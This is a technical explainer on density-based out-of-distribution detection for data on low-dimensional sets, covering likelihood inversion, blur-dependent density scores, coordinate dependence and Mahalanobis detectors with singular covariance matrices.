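# Density-based out-of-distribution detection when data lie on low-dimensional sets

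## What is density-based detection, and when is a data distribution degenerate?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", possibly with high confidence. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes how OOD detectors can help: if a detector flags the photograph first, the system can abstain or hand the case to a person.

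Density-based detectors estimate how densely the training data lie around an input and flag the input if the estimate is low. They assume, in the words of the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that normal data have a higher likelihood than anomalous data. Likelihood here means the density that a trained model assigns to an input, usually given as a logarithm. This approach assumes that the data have a density. Data that lie on a curve, in a flat subspace or on scattered points have no density, but the detector still returns a number for them.

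### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A developer builds a scoring function, which turns any input into a single number, using only a training sample of in-distribution inputs (those drawn from the training distribution). The developer then picks a threshold. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) treats the resulting detector as a binary classifier with the score as an intermediate step. In density-based detection, the score is the log-likelihood, and the detector flags any input whose score falls below the threshold.

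A common threshold accepts 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% and requires no OOD data. The miss rate, however, depends on which OOD distribution the detector encounters, and the developer does not know that in advance.

Researchers often compare detectors using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random in-distribution input as more normal than a random OOD input. Suppose three in-distribution inputs get log-likelihoods of −10, −12 and −15, and two OOD inputs get −11 and −20. The input at −10 scores higher than both OOD inputs, while those at −12 and −15 score higher than only the one at −20. The detector therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.67. A tied pair counts as half correct. An AUROC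 of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 1,000 to every log-likelihood doesn't change it. Computing it requires samples from both distributions, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit in its definition of the task. An AUROC therefore describes a detector's performance on one pair of datasets, and a detector that does very well on one pair can fail on another.

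### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

An outlier is a rare input from the training distribution itself. An OOD input comes from some other distribution, and it need not look rare at all. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, separate the two with an example that fits on one line. The training data follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned its density perfectly. The OOD data are also normal with mean 0, but their standard deviation ε is small. The average log-likelihoods are then

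- in-distribution: −½ log 2π − ½
- OOD: −½ log 2π − ε²/2

so the OOD data score higher for every ε below 1. The AUROC works out at (2/π)·arctan ε, which for ε = 0.1 is about 0.063. The detector gets roughly 94 pairs in 100 the wrong way round, with a flawless model and no degeneracy anywhere. Meanwhile a training input of 4 or beyond in either direction, which the standard normal distribution produces about once in 16,000 draws, gets a very low score. As a test for outliers the density has done its job. It was never a test for membership of this other distribution.

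By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal tests, no score separates OOD from in-distribution inputs better than the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. A developer without OOD data cannot compute the numerator. Thresholding the in-distribution density alone is equivalent to treating the numerator as a constant, which assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over a large region. Zhang and Wischik trace this choice to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change of coordinates alters the density but not the ratio. For example, recording brightness on a logarithmic scale can change which image has the highest density and so counts as the most normal.

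They also give an example in which a worse model makes a better detector. The training data are standard normal, and the OOD data are normal with mean 2 and variance 1. The true density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with its mean far to the left describes the training data very poorly, but it reaches 0.92 because it ranks inputs as the optimal ratio does.

Papers define OOD detection differently. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) treats anomaly detection and OOD detection as one task, whereas Li and colleagues treat them as separate. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses a third definition for its theorems, under which an input is OOD if it lies outside the support, the smallest closed set that holds all of a distribution's probability. A point outside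 the support is called off-support. The support of the standard normal distribution is the whole real line, so under this definition no number is OOD for it, not even 1,000.

### Density, and four ways to lack one

A density gives the probability per unit of volume at each point, and its integral over a region is the probability of that region. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, the uniform distribution on an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout. A region of high density can also have very little probability if its volume is small enough. A Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates of unit variance has its highest density at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from it. Low density is therefore not the same as a lack of samples, as Zhang and Wischik stress.

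If all the data lie on a line in a plane, their distribution has no density. The line has zero area, so any function integrates to zero over it, but a density would have to integrate to one there because the data fall on the line with probability one. A distribution that puts positive probability on a set of zero volume is called degenerate, or not absolutely continuous. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) works through the case of a curve and shows that one can still define probability per unit of length along it, but this is a different quantity from probability per unit of area. A distribution is also degenerate if only some of its probability lies on a set of zero volume. For example, if a rain gauge reads exactly zero on dry days and varies continuously on wet ones, the dry days make the distribution of its readings degenerate.

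Ordinary data can easily be degenerate. Suppose a dataset consists of 28 × 28 grayscale images whose outermost ring of pixels is always black. The ring has 108 pixels, so the data vary in at most 676 of their 784 coordinates and lie in a flat subspace. An image with a single gray pixel in the ring is off-support, even if the rest of it looks normal.

A table of invoices with columns for net price, tax and total has the same defect, but it is harder to see. The total is the sum of the other two columns, so every row lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. Checking each column on its own does not reveal this, because all three vary.

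Integer pixel values are a third case, and they affect nearly every image dataset. An 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 values, so the possible 28 × 28 images form a finite set of points, which has no volume. The usual remedy, called dequantization, is to add a little random noise to each pixel before fitting a model. Uniform noise one grey level wide turns each point into a small cube and gives the distribution a density. It also spreads the value of each pixel in the black border over one grey level. Preprocessing can therefore determine whether the distribution is exactly degenerate, but the data remain extremely thin in some directions even after the noise is added.

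The last case is the circle. Suppose each data point consists of the two coordinates of a point on the unit circle, with its angle chosen uniformly at random. No weighted sum of the coordinates is constant, and the data have the same variance in every direction, as a round blob would. They still lie on a curve with no area, so a test that checks only for flat subspaces will not detect that the distribution is degenerate.

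### The manifold hypothesis and intrinsic dimension

The manifold hypothesis, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues state it, is that high-dimensional data of interest often lie on an unknown manifold of lower dimension. A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, such as a smooth curve or surface. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates used to write the data down, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data can vary. The circle, for example, has ambient dimension 2 and intrinsic dimension 1. If the support consists of several pieces, such as a sheet with a thread attached, each piece has its own dimension. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point is the dimension of the piece containing it, so it is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread.

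The informal argument for the hypothesis is that filling in pixels at random would practically never produce a natural image, while slightly deforming a natural image gives another one. The measurements come mostly from a few image collections, which also serve as the standard test pairs for OOD detection. CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN holds colour photographs of house numbers. Images in both have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. MNIST holds handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grayscale pixels. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced the dataset of the same name as a harder replacement for MNIST, with 70,000 pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in the same format. Because the formats match within each pair, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can score SVHN images, and one trained on Fashion-MNIST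 can score MNIST digits.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated dimension from distances between neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it if the data lie on a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. If T₁, …, Tₖ are the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, the local estimate is the inverse of the average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1. The global estimate is the harmonic mean of the local estimates over the dataset. With k = 20 they obtained 13 for MNIST, 19 for SVHN and 26 for CIFAR-10. As a check, they ran the estimator on artificial images from a generator with 10 free inputs, and the estimates settled around 10. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a higher intrinsic dimension for Fashion-MNIST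 than for MNIST.

The exact figures are less trustworthy than their order of magnitude. With k = 3, Pope and colleagues' estimates drop to 7 for MNIST, 9 for SVHN and 13 for CIFAR-10. TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, gives 15, 7 and 11 in the figures that Kim and colleagues reproduce, so MNIST moves from the lowest of the three to the highest. Pope and colleagues had set TwoNN aside because it gave unreasonable values in their preliminary runs. Both methods still give SVHN a lower dimension than CIFAR-10, and put all three datasets far below their ambient dimension. The intrinsic dimension is 2% or less of the ambient dimension for these images, but between 39% and 81% for four tabular datasets that Kim and colleagues list.

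None of this proves that images lie exactly on a manifold. Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis controversial, and no finite sample is enough to distinguish a set of zero volume from a very thin one with positive volume. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues defend the exact version as a useful first approximation because it explains much of what goes wrong with trained models.

### The models that supply the density

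The simplest density model is a single Gaussian, which requires only the mean and covariance matrix of the training data. Its log-density falls with the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, often itself a Gaussian, on every training point and averages the bumps. It can follow any shape, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the ambient dimension unless the data have lower-dimensional structure.

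A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns Gaussian noise into data. Run backwards, as a function f from data x to noise, it gives an exact density by the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. In one dimension, if f doubles lengths, the density at x is twice the noise density at f(x), because the same probability occupies half the space. In a well-known test result, Glow, a flow from 2018, had an AUROC of 0.064 when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, according to a 2021 measurement quoted by Kim and colleagues. This is a case of likelihood inversion, in which OOD inputs get higher likelihoods than in-distribution inputs.

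A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a short code, reconstructs the input from that code with a decoder network and, in its common form, adds Gaussian noise to the reconstruction. Its likelihood is an integral over all codes and cannot be computed exactly, so training maximises a lower bound instead. An energy-based model uses a network to give each input an energy E(x) and sets the density proportional to exp(−E(x)). The constant of proportionality cannot be computed in practice, but it is the same for every input, so a detector can rank inputs by energy without it.

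Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise that has been added to the training data in increasing amounts. At each noise level, a network learns to estimate the direction in which the log-density of the noisy data rises fastest. Starting from pure noise and following these directions produces new samples. The network also defines a continuous normalizing flow, which can be used to compute a likelihood.

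Flows, variational autoencoders with Gaussian noise, energy-based models and kernel estimates with Gaussian bumps all have, by construction, a positive density over the whole ambient space, whether or not the data distribution has a density.

### Two errors

This mismatch causes two errors. The first is scoring an off-support input as normal. In the unit circle example, the centre is off-support because no training point can fall there. It is also the mean of the data, so a fitted Gaussian has its highest density there and rates the centre as the most normal point in the plane. More flexible models can also make this error. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an example that places a circle in three-dimensional space and adds a motion along the third axis. The usual density computation for a continuous flow often overrates OOD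 points in this example.

The other error is a meaningless ranking among inputs that all lie on low-dimensional sets. Suppose one group of inputs lies on a curve and another on a surface. Probability density is measured per centimetre on the curve and per square centimetre on the surface, so a density of 3 on the curve can't be compared with a density of 2 on the surface. A model with a density in the ambient space still gives both groups values in the same unit, and a detector will rank inputs by those values. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) illustrates how this can cause detection to fail, with Fashion-MNIST as training data and MNIST as the OOD set. If the model's density has a sharp ridge along the lower-dimensional set of MNIST digits, each digit gets a high likelihood, even though the model would almost never generate one because the ridge takes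 up so little volume.

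## What does a density score mean when the data fill no volume?

When the training data come from a degenerate distribution, the number that a detector returns must describe something other than their density. For a kernel density estimate, it is easy to work out what. Averaged over all possible training samples, the estimate equals the density of the data after someone has added random noise in the shape of its bumps. Rinaldo and Wasserman (2010), in *Generalized Density Clustering*, call this the mollified density. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s (a blur of width s), its value at a point y in D dimensions is

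p_s(y) = average over data points x of (2πs²)^(−D/2) · exp(−|y − x|²/2s²)

Brosse and Dalalyan (2026) point out in *Boundary-layer asymptotics for Gaussian-smoothed singular measures* that this function is smooth and positive everywhere for any s above zero, even if the data have no density of their own.

Other models also blur the data, though less obviously. A diffusion model adds Gaussian noise by design, and a flow trained on dequantized images learns the density of noisy images. A flow trained without added noise is limited in how steep its density can be, which has a similar effect, though the developer doesn't choose the width of the blur. No training method avoids this. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if a sequence of models with ordinary densities converges to a degenerate distribution, the densities grow without limit arbitrarily close to every point of the support. At almost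 every point off the support, they come arbitrarily close to zero. A model with moderate scores on the support therefore only approximates the distribution, and its scores depend on how close the approximation is.

### How the score changes with the blur

*LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with uniform distributions on a square, an interval and a single point in a plane. Doubling the width of a small blur leaves the density in the middle of the square unchanged, halves it on the interval and quarters it at the point. Inside the square, each location gains as much probability from its neighbours as it loses to them. On the interval, this balance holds only along the line, because no probability comes in from the sides.

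The general rule follows from splitting the Gaussian bump into two factors. Suppose x lies on a d-dimensional piece of the support, and let r(x) be the density within that piece, measured per unit of length on a curve or per unit of area on a surface. Close to x the piece is almost flat. The bump is the product of a Gaussian in the d directions along the piece and a Gaussian in the D − d directions perpendicular to it. Nearby data have practically no perpendicular displacement, so the perpendicular factor is at its peak, (2πs²)^(−(D−d)/2). The other factor averages r over a neighbourhood of width s, and this average approaches r(x) as s shrinks. Hence

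p_s(x) ≈ r(x) · (2πs²)^(−(D−d)/2)

The argument also holds for curved sets, because at distance s from x a smooth piece departs from its tangent plane by only about s². Tempczyk and colleagues prove that log p_s(x) equals (d − D)·log s plus a term that stays bounded. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) proves that the slope of log p_s(x) against log s tends to d − D, even when the support consists of separate pieces with different dimensions. An earlier proof of the slope result covered only flat pieces.

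### A square and a segment

For example, a distribution in three-dimensional space could spread 99% of its probability evenly over a flat square with sides of length 1, and the other 1% evenly along a straight segment of length 1, well away from the square. The density is then 0.99 per unit of area within the square and 0.01 per unit of length within the segment. The rule gives scores of 0.99/(√(2π)·s) for the square and 0.01/(2πs²) for the segment.

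| Blur width s | Score on the square | Score on the segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 39.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.004 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 395 | 1,592 |

The scores are equal at s ≈ 0.00403. The square looks more normal than the segment with a wider blur and less normal with a narrower one, although the data don't change. Here the dimensions differ by one, so halving s doubles the segment's score relative to the square's. Pope and colleagues' dimension estimates for CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ by seven. For two pieces with that difference, halving s would change the ratio of their scores by a factor of 128.

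These figures are for points away from the edges. Brosse and Dalalyan calculate the score at boundaries, where smoothing spreads probability past the support and none comes back from the other side. To leading order, the score there is the interior score multiplied by the share of the Gaussian that falls on the support's side of the boundary, which is a half at an edge of the square and a quarter at a corner. At s = 0.01, a corner of the square therefore scores 9.9, less than the middle of the segment.

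Suppose a developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of the data. At s = 0.01 the detector flags the whole segment and a strip about 0.01 wide along the edges of the square. At s = 0.001 it accepts the whole segment, and every false alarm falls on the square.

The blur also determines how well the detector catches off-support inputs. At a perpendicular distance v from a piece, the score falls by a factor of exp(−v²/2s²), apart from a curvature correction that *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) derives. For example, no training point can lie 0.01 above the middle of the square. A point there scores 24 at s = 0.01, which is more than any point on the segment, but less than 10⁻¹⁹ at s = 0.001. A narrow blur is thus very good at exposing off-support inputs, but it also makes the dimension of each piece dominate the ranking on the support.

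Real data may be thin without lying exactly on a lower-dimensional set, and then their dimension depends on the scale. Tempczyk and colleagues give the example of slightly noisy measurements of a particle's position on a plane, stored as rounded numbers. At the scale of the rounding step, the data are isolated points on a grid, with dimension 0. At the scale of the noise, they form a two-dimensional cloud, and at larger scales they look like a one-dimensional track. The d in the rule is the dimension at scale s. If the data had a density and the track were merely thin, the scores would stop rising once s was well below the track's thickness.

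### Probability is density times volume

Both rankings of the square and the segment are consistent with the probabilities. Blurring turns the square into a slab with an effective thickness of √(2π)·s. At s = 0.001, the slab's volume is about 0.0025, and multiplying this by its score of 395 gives its probability, 0.99. The segment becomes a rod with an effective cross-section of 2πs², or about 0.0000063. Multiplying this by the rod's length of 1 and its score of 1,592 gives 0.01. The segment scores higher because its 1% of the probability fills a volume about 400 times smaller. Judging how often data fall in a region therefore requires knowing the region's volume as well as its density.

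*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* makes the same point with two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is a common sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other is a rare thin line, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If the line has probability δ, its peak density is higher than the sheet's whenever ε is less than σδ. The paper uses this possibility to explain likelihood inversion.

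An input can also be scored by the probability of a small ball around it, which is defined for every distribution. Balls of equal radius have equal volume, so this score ranks inputs the same way as a density blurred with uniform noise. The developer still has to choose a scale, now a radius instead of a blur width, and the ranking can depend on that choice. In the example, the order of the square and the segment flips at a radius of about 0.0064.

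### Kernel estimates as the bandwidth shrinks

The bandwidth, h, of a kernel density estimate is the width of its bumps. In standard theory, h shrinks slowly as the sample grows, so that the estimate converges to the true density. Degenerate data have no density for it to converge to. Chen (2018), in *Generalized Cluster Trees and Singular Measures*, shows that on a d-dimensional piece in D-dimensional space, the expected estimate grows in proportion to h^(−(D−d)) as h shrinks. It converges only if multiplied by h^(D−d) and a constant, and in practice nobody knows d at each point.

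Chen's example is a variable that equals exactly 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise follows a standard normal distribution. With a flat bump that extends h to either side, every point within h of 2 gets an expected score of at least 0.15/h. For h = 0.01 that is 15, even at 2.005, where the continuous part of the distribution has a density of only 0.037. Shrinking h narrows the region of inflated scores but raises the scores within it, so the estimate never becomes accurate at all points at once. But the order of any two fixed points settles as h shrinks. Points on the same piece, or on pieces of equal dimension, are ordered by r. Otherwise, the point on the lower-dimensional piece scores higher. Density ranking turns this ordering into a score.

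Rinaldo and Wasserman keep the bandwidth fixed instead. They define a cluster as a connected region of high density, and they want clustering to work even when the data have no density. Suppose the distribution consists of a few separate points, each with positive probability. For a small enough fixed h and a suitable threshold, the blurred density exceeds the threshold on separate blobs, one around each point. The blobs are larger than the true clusters, but the extra region has zero probability, so new data never fall in it and the permanent blur does not harm the clustering. The estimate converges to the blurred density, and its largest error shrinks like √(log n / n) with n samples, whatever the number of dimensions.

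This argument does not apply unchanged to OOD detection. The excess is harmless in clustering because every new point comes from the training distribution, but OOD inputs can fall in the excess, and a detector with a fixed bandwidth accepts them. The convergence rate also omits a constant that grows quickly as h shrinks, and faster in higher dimensions.

Sample size sets a lower limit on the bandwidth. With 10,000 samples from the square and the segment, a new point on the square is typically about 0.005 from its nearest neighbour. If the Gaussian bumps have width 0.001, that distance is five widths, and roughly half of such points score below 1, although the average score is 395. A detector with this bandwidth would flag a large share of normal inputs. Rinaldo and Wasserman note that least-squares cross-validation, a common way to choose the bandwidth h, gives h = 0 if single points have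 positive probability. They instead choose the h that maximises the share of held-out points above the density threshold, minus the threshold times the volume of the region above it.

### A perfect density in other coordinates

A density score can also mislead when the density exists and the detector computes it exactly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, observe that the same object can be recorded in many ways. An image, for example, can be stored as a bitmap or an encrypted file, and both hold the same information if the conversion is reversible. Whether the image is an anomaly should not depend on the format. They propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's results should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.

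Density scores violate this principle because a change of coordinates that stretches a region lowers its density. Le Lan and Dinh show that the right change can produce any ranking at all. Let p be the true density, positive everywhere on a convex set. The construction goes as follows:

1. Choose any continuous function g as the desired score, provided it stays above some positive number.
2. Keep every coordinate except the last.
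3. Replace the last coordinate, x_D, with the integral of p/g along that axis from 0 to x_D. Since p/g is positive, the new coordinate always increases with the old one, so the change is invertible.
4. This change stretches volume near x by a factor of p(x)/g(x). The new density is the old one divided by the stretch, p(x) ÷ (p(x)/g(x)), which is g(x).

For example, let 90% of the data lie evenly on the left half of the interval from 0 to 1, and 10% on the right half. The densities are 1.8 and 0.2, and a detector that flags the lowest-scoring 10% flags the right half. Now stretch the left half ninefold and compress the right half ninefold. The left half has density 0.2 and the right half 1.8, so the detector accepts everything on the right and raises all its alarms on the left. Each half has kept its probability. (The density jumps at the midpoint here, but a steep ramp would do just as well.)

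If g is 1 everywhere, every input gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. In one dimension, this means replacing each measurement with its percentile.

Requiring the new coordinates to follow a known distribution, such as the Gaussian that a normalizing flow uses, does not prevent such manipulation in two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh first make the distribution uniform and, if necessary, apply a linear map so that a disc centred midway between two chosen points fits inside its support. They then rotate the inner part of the disc by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing at the rim, and undo the earlier steps. The rotation preserves volume, so the overall distribution is unchanged, but the two points have swapped places and densities.

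### Can the original coordinates be trusted?

The theorem shows that a density has no fixed relation to anomalies if any coordinates are allowed, but nobody designs a camera by its construction, and the usual coordinates can still be good ones. Suppose a faulty thermometer reports values spread evenly between −50 and 50 degrees. Ranking readings from lowest to highest density in degrees then gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest by the optimal score, the ratio of OOD to in-distribution density. On an unevenly stretched scale, the two rankings would generally differ. Choosing degrees therefore builds in knowledge of how the thermometer fails.

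Le Lan and Dinh accept that coordinates can carry prior knowledge, but want the developer to state and justify it. They point out that engineers tune cameras for purposes unrelated to anomaly detection, and that datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN have been arbitrarily downsampled. They also construct an image on which density scoring fails in ordinary pixel coordinates. Nearly all its pixels are shades of black, spread over a volume of 1,000 in colour space. About one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, each within a volume of 1. Black and white have the same density, so a perfect density detector flags only the grey pixels, whereas a person would pick out the white ones. The example depends on human intuition as the standard, since the grey pixels are the rarest.

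Their preferred remedy is to divide the data density by an explicit background density that describes where anomalies are likely to fall. This ratio is the same in any coordinates, but the developer has to guess the background. A plain density score implies a flat background, which is a good guess for the thermometer but a poor one for photographs, because images drawn uniformly from pixel space look like static, unlike anomalies such as house numbers.

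### Which problems are special to degenerate data?

Le Lan and Dinh assume a positive density throughout, so the dependence on coordinates also arises when the data are not degenerate. Blur affects the two kinds of data differently. If the data have a continuous density, the scores approach it as the blur narrows, and the ranking of any two points with different densities eventually stops changing. On a degenerate distribution, the scores have no finite limit, and the ratio between scores on pieces of different dimension grows without bound. A smooth change of coordinates cannot undo this, because it changes the density within each piece only by a finite factor, though it can still reorder points on the same piece.

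Degenerate data also have an advantage, which is that whether an input is off-support does not depend on the coordinates. A change of coordinates that is continuous in both directions maps the support of the original data onto the support of the transformed data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* assumes that in-distribution and OOD data lie on sets that do not overlap, because otherwise the task would be ill-posed. Le Lan and Dinh agree that an off-support input is arguably an anomaly, but doubt that image datasets are disjoint, since even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. A density model adds a similar blur, so its density falls gradually around the support instead of dropping to zero at the edge, and the developer must choose a threshold.

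## What does a Gaussian detector do with directions in which the training data never vary?

A Gaussian detector scores an input x by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ of the training data,

M²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where Σ is their covariance matrix, and flags inputs with large distances. In full, the log-density of the fitted Gaussian is

log p(x) = −½ M²(x) − ½ log det Σ − (D/2) log 2π

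and only the first term depends on x.

The covariance matrix has D perpendicular eigenvectors, and the data are uncorrelated along them. If λᵢ is the variance of the training data along the i-th eigenvector, and yᵢ is the deviation of x from the mean in that direction, the distance becomes

M²(x) = y₁²/λ₁ + … + y_D²/λ_D

A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score in a direction with variance 1, and 400 in a direction with variance 0.01. In a direction with zero variance, the formula divides by zero. Σ then has no inverse and log det Σ is minus infinity, so the fitted Gaussian has no density, but the software still has to return a number.

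### Replacing the inverse

Suppose the training data lie on the line x₂ = 0 in a plane, with x₁ standard normal. The variance is 1 along the line and 0 across it.

One common replacement is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores the other directions. The point (0, 5) then gets distance 0, the same as the mean, although no training point can fall there. The point (3, 0) is rare but lies on the line, and it gets distance 9. With a threshold of 3.84, which accepts 95% of the data, the detector flags (3, 0) and accepts (0, 5).

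Another option is to add a small constant ε to every diagonal entry of Σ. Each variance λᵢ becomes λᵢ + ε, so none is zero and the ordinary inverse exists.

In *Anomaly detection on streamed data*, Cochrane, Lyons and colleagues (2020) propose a third distance, the variance norm. It is the largest value at x − μ of any weighted sum of the coordinates that has variance at most 1 over the training data. In the example, the sum a·x₁ + b·x₂ has variance a², so a cannot exceed 1 but b can be any number. For (3, 0) the largest value is 3, or 9 when squared. For (0, 5) the value is 5b, which has no upper limit, so the distance is infinite.

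| Squared distance of | (3, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ε = 0.01 | 8.9 | 2,500 | 1 |
| ε = 0.000001 | 9.0 | 25,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Variance norm | 9 | infinite | infinite |

As the constant ε added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix shrinks towards zero, the scores approach the variance norm, which is infinite for any point off the line containing the training data. The pseudo-inverse ignores a point's distance from that line. A detector with a tiny ε therefore gives almost the same scores as a pseudo-inverse detector to points on the line, but much higher scores to points off it.

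Lyons and McLeod (2024), in *Signature Methods in Machine Learning*, give the general rule that the variance norm equals the pseudo-inverse distance on the span of the data and is infinite everywhere else. The span here is the smallest flat set that contains all the training points. They also explain that moving an input in a zero-variance direction takes it off the span without changing its pseudo-inverse score, so the pseudo-inverse distance cannot detect the move.

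The variance norm can still miss inputs off the support, because the support may be curved while the span is flat. Lyons and McLeod give the example of data spread evenly around the equator of a unit sphere. The variances are ½, ½ and 0, so every training point has a squared distance of 2 from the mean. The pseudo-inverse gives the north pole a distance of 0, while the variance norm gives it an infinite distance. Both give the centre of the sphere a distance of 0, because it is the mean. Cochrane and colleagues therefore use conformance, the distance to the nearest training point rather than to the mean. The centre then gets a squared distance of 2, while a new point on the equator gets almost 0. The Christoffel function extends the distance itself to curved sets by using polynomials in place of weighted sums.

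### How large should the constant be?

Adding ε to the diagonal gives the covariance the data would have if independent Gaussian noise of variance ε were added to each coordinate. The constant therefore sets the tolerance in zero-variance directions, where a deviation of √ε adds 1 to the score. If a slightly noisier sensor moves inputs 0.1 off the line, their scores rise by 1 with ε = 0.01 but by 10,000 with ε = 0.000001, so with the smaller constant the detector flags every reading because of harmless noise.

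The developer cannot use held-out training data to choose ε. These data never leave the line, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them gives a 5% false-alarm rate for any ε. To choose ε, the developer has to know how far harmless inputs will be from the line once the detector is in use.

The effect of ε also depends on the units. Recording x₂ in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared deviations by 10,000 while ε stays the same. Such a rescaling does not change the ordinary Mahalanobis distance or the variance norm. *COMBOOD* (2026) notes that a very large constant outweighs the variances and leaves roughly the plain Euclidean distance.

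The constants used in practice vary widely. *PaDiM* (2020), a detector of defects in industrial images, fits a Gaussian to network features at each image position and adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives this constant as 0.01. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* adds 0.000001 to the sum of the squared deviations rather than to their average, which with 50,000 training images is equivalent to adding 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the covariance.

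Fortuna, another software library, uses the pseudo-inverse for the same Gaussian model, so the two libraries would give opposite results for (0, 5). A comment in Fortuna's code justifies the pseudo-inverse as equivalent to the inverse when the covariance is non-singular, but a replacement for the inverse is needed only when the covariance is singular. Developers can also use a pseudo-inverse without choosing to, because scikit-learn's *EmpiricalCovariance*, a standard covariance estimator, stores it by default.

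The pseudo-inverse also has a hidden setting, the cutoff below which the software counts a variance as zero. It needs this cutoff because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny variances. When a direction's variance falls below the cutoff, its weight drops from enormous to zero.

### Gaussian detectors on classifier features

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to a trained classifier's features, the numbers its layers compute from an image. They estimated one mean per class and a single covariance pooled over all classes, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest class mean. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the distance alone distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's top probability. Combining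 several layers and slightly perturbing each input raised the AUROC to 0.991, with settings tuned on 1,000 images from each dataset.

The formula of Lee and colleagues uses the ordinary inverse of the covariance matrix. According to Zisselman and Tamar (2020, under "Degenerate case"), Lee and colleagues propose the pseudo-inverse if the covariance does not have full rank, meaning that the data vary in only k < D directions. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, Zisselman and Tamar's paper, describes this as equivalent to keeping k of the coordinates and treating the rest as functions of those. That holds for inputs in the span of the data, but not for others. If the data lie on the line x₂ = x₁, with x₁ standard normal, the point (3, −3) has a squared distance of 0 with the pseudo-inverse and 9 with x₁ alone.

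"Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection" extends the Gaussian model with a detector called the residual flow. The paper shows that fitting a linear normalizing flow by maximum likelihood gives the same mean and covariance as fitting a Gaussian. The detector adds ten non-linear blocks that initially change nothing, so the model starts out as the Gaussian and training improves on it. For degenerate features, the detector first projects the data onto the k eigenvectors with non-zero variance and divides each result by its standard deviation. The flow receives only these k numbers, so no amount of training lets it detect a deviation in a zero-variance direction.

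The extra flexibility still improved detection in their 2020 tests. These used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images. The Gaussian detected 38.4% of images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and the more flexible model detected 70.4%. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) has since improved the plain distance as well by normalizing the feature vectors, and reports consistently fewer errors on 44 ImageNet classifiers.

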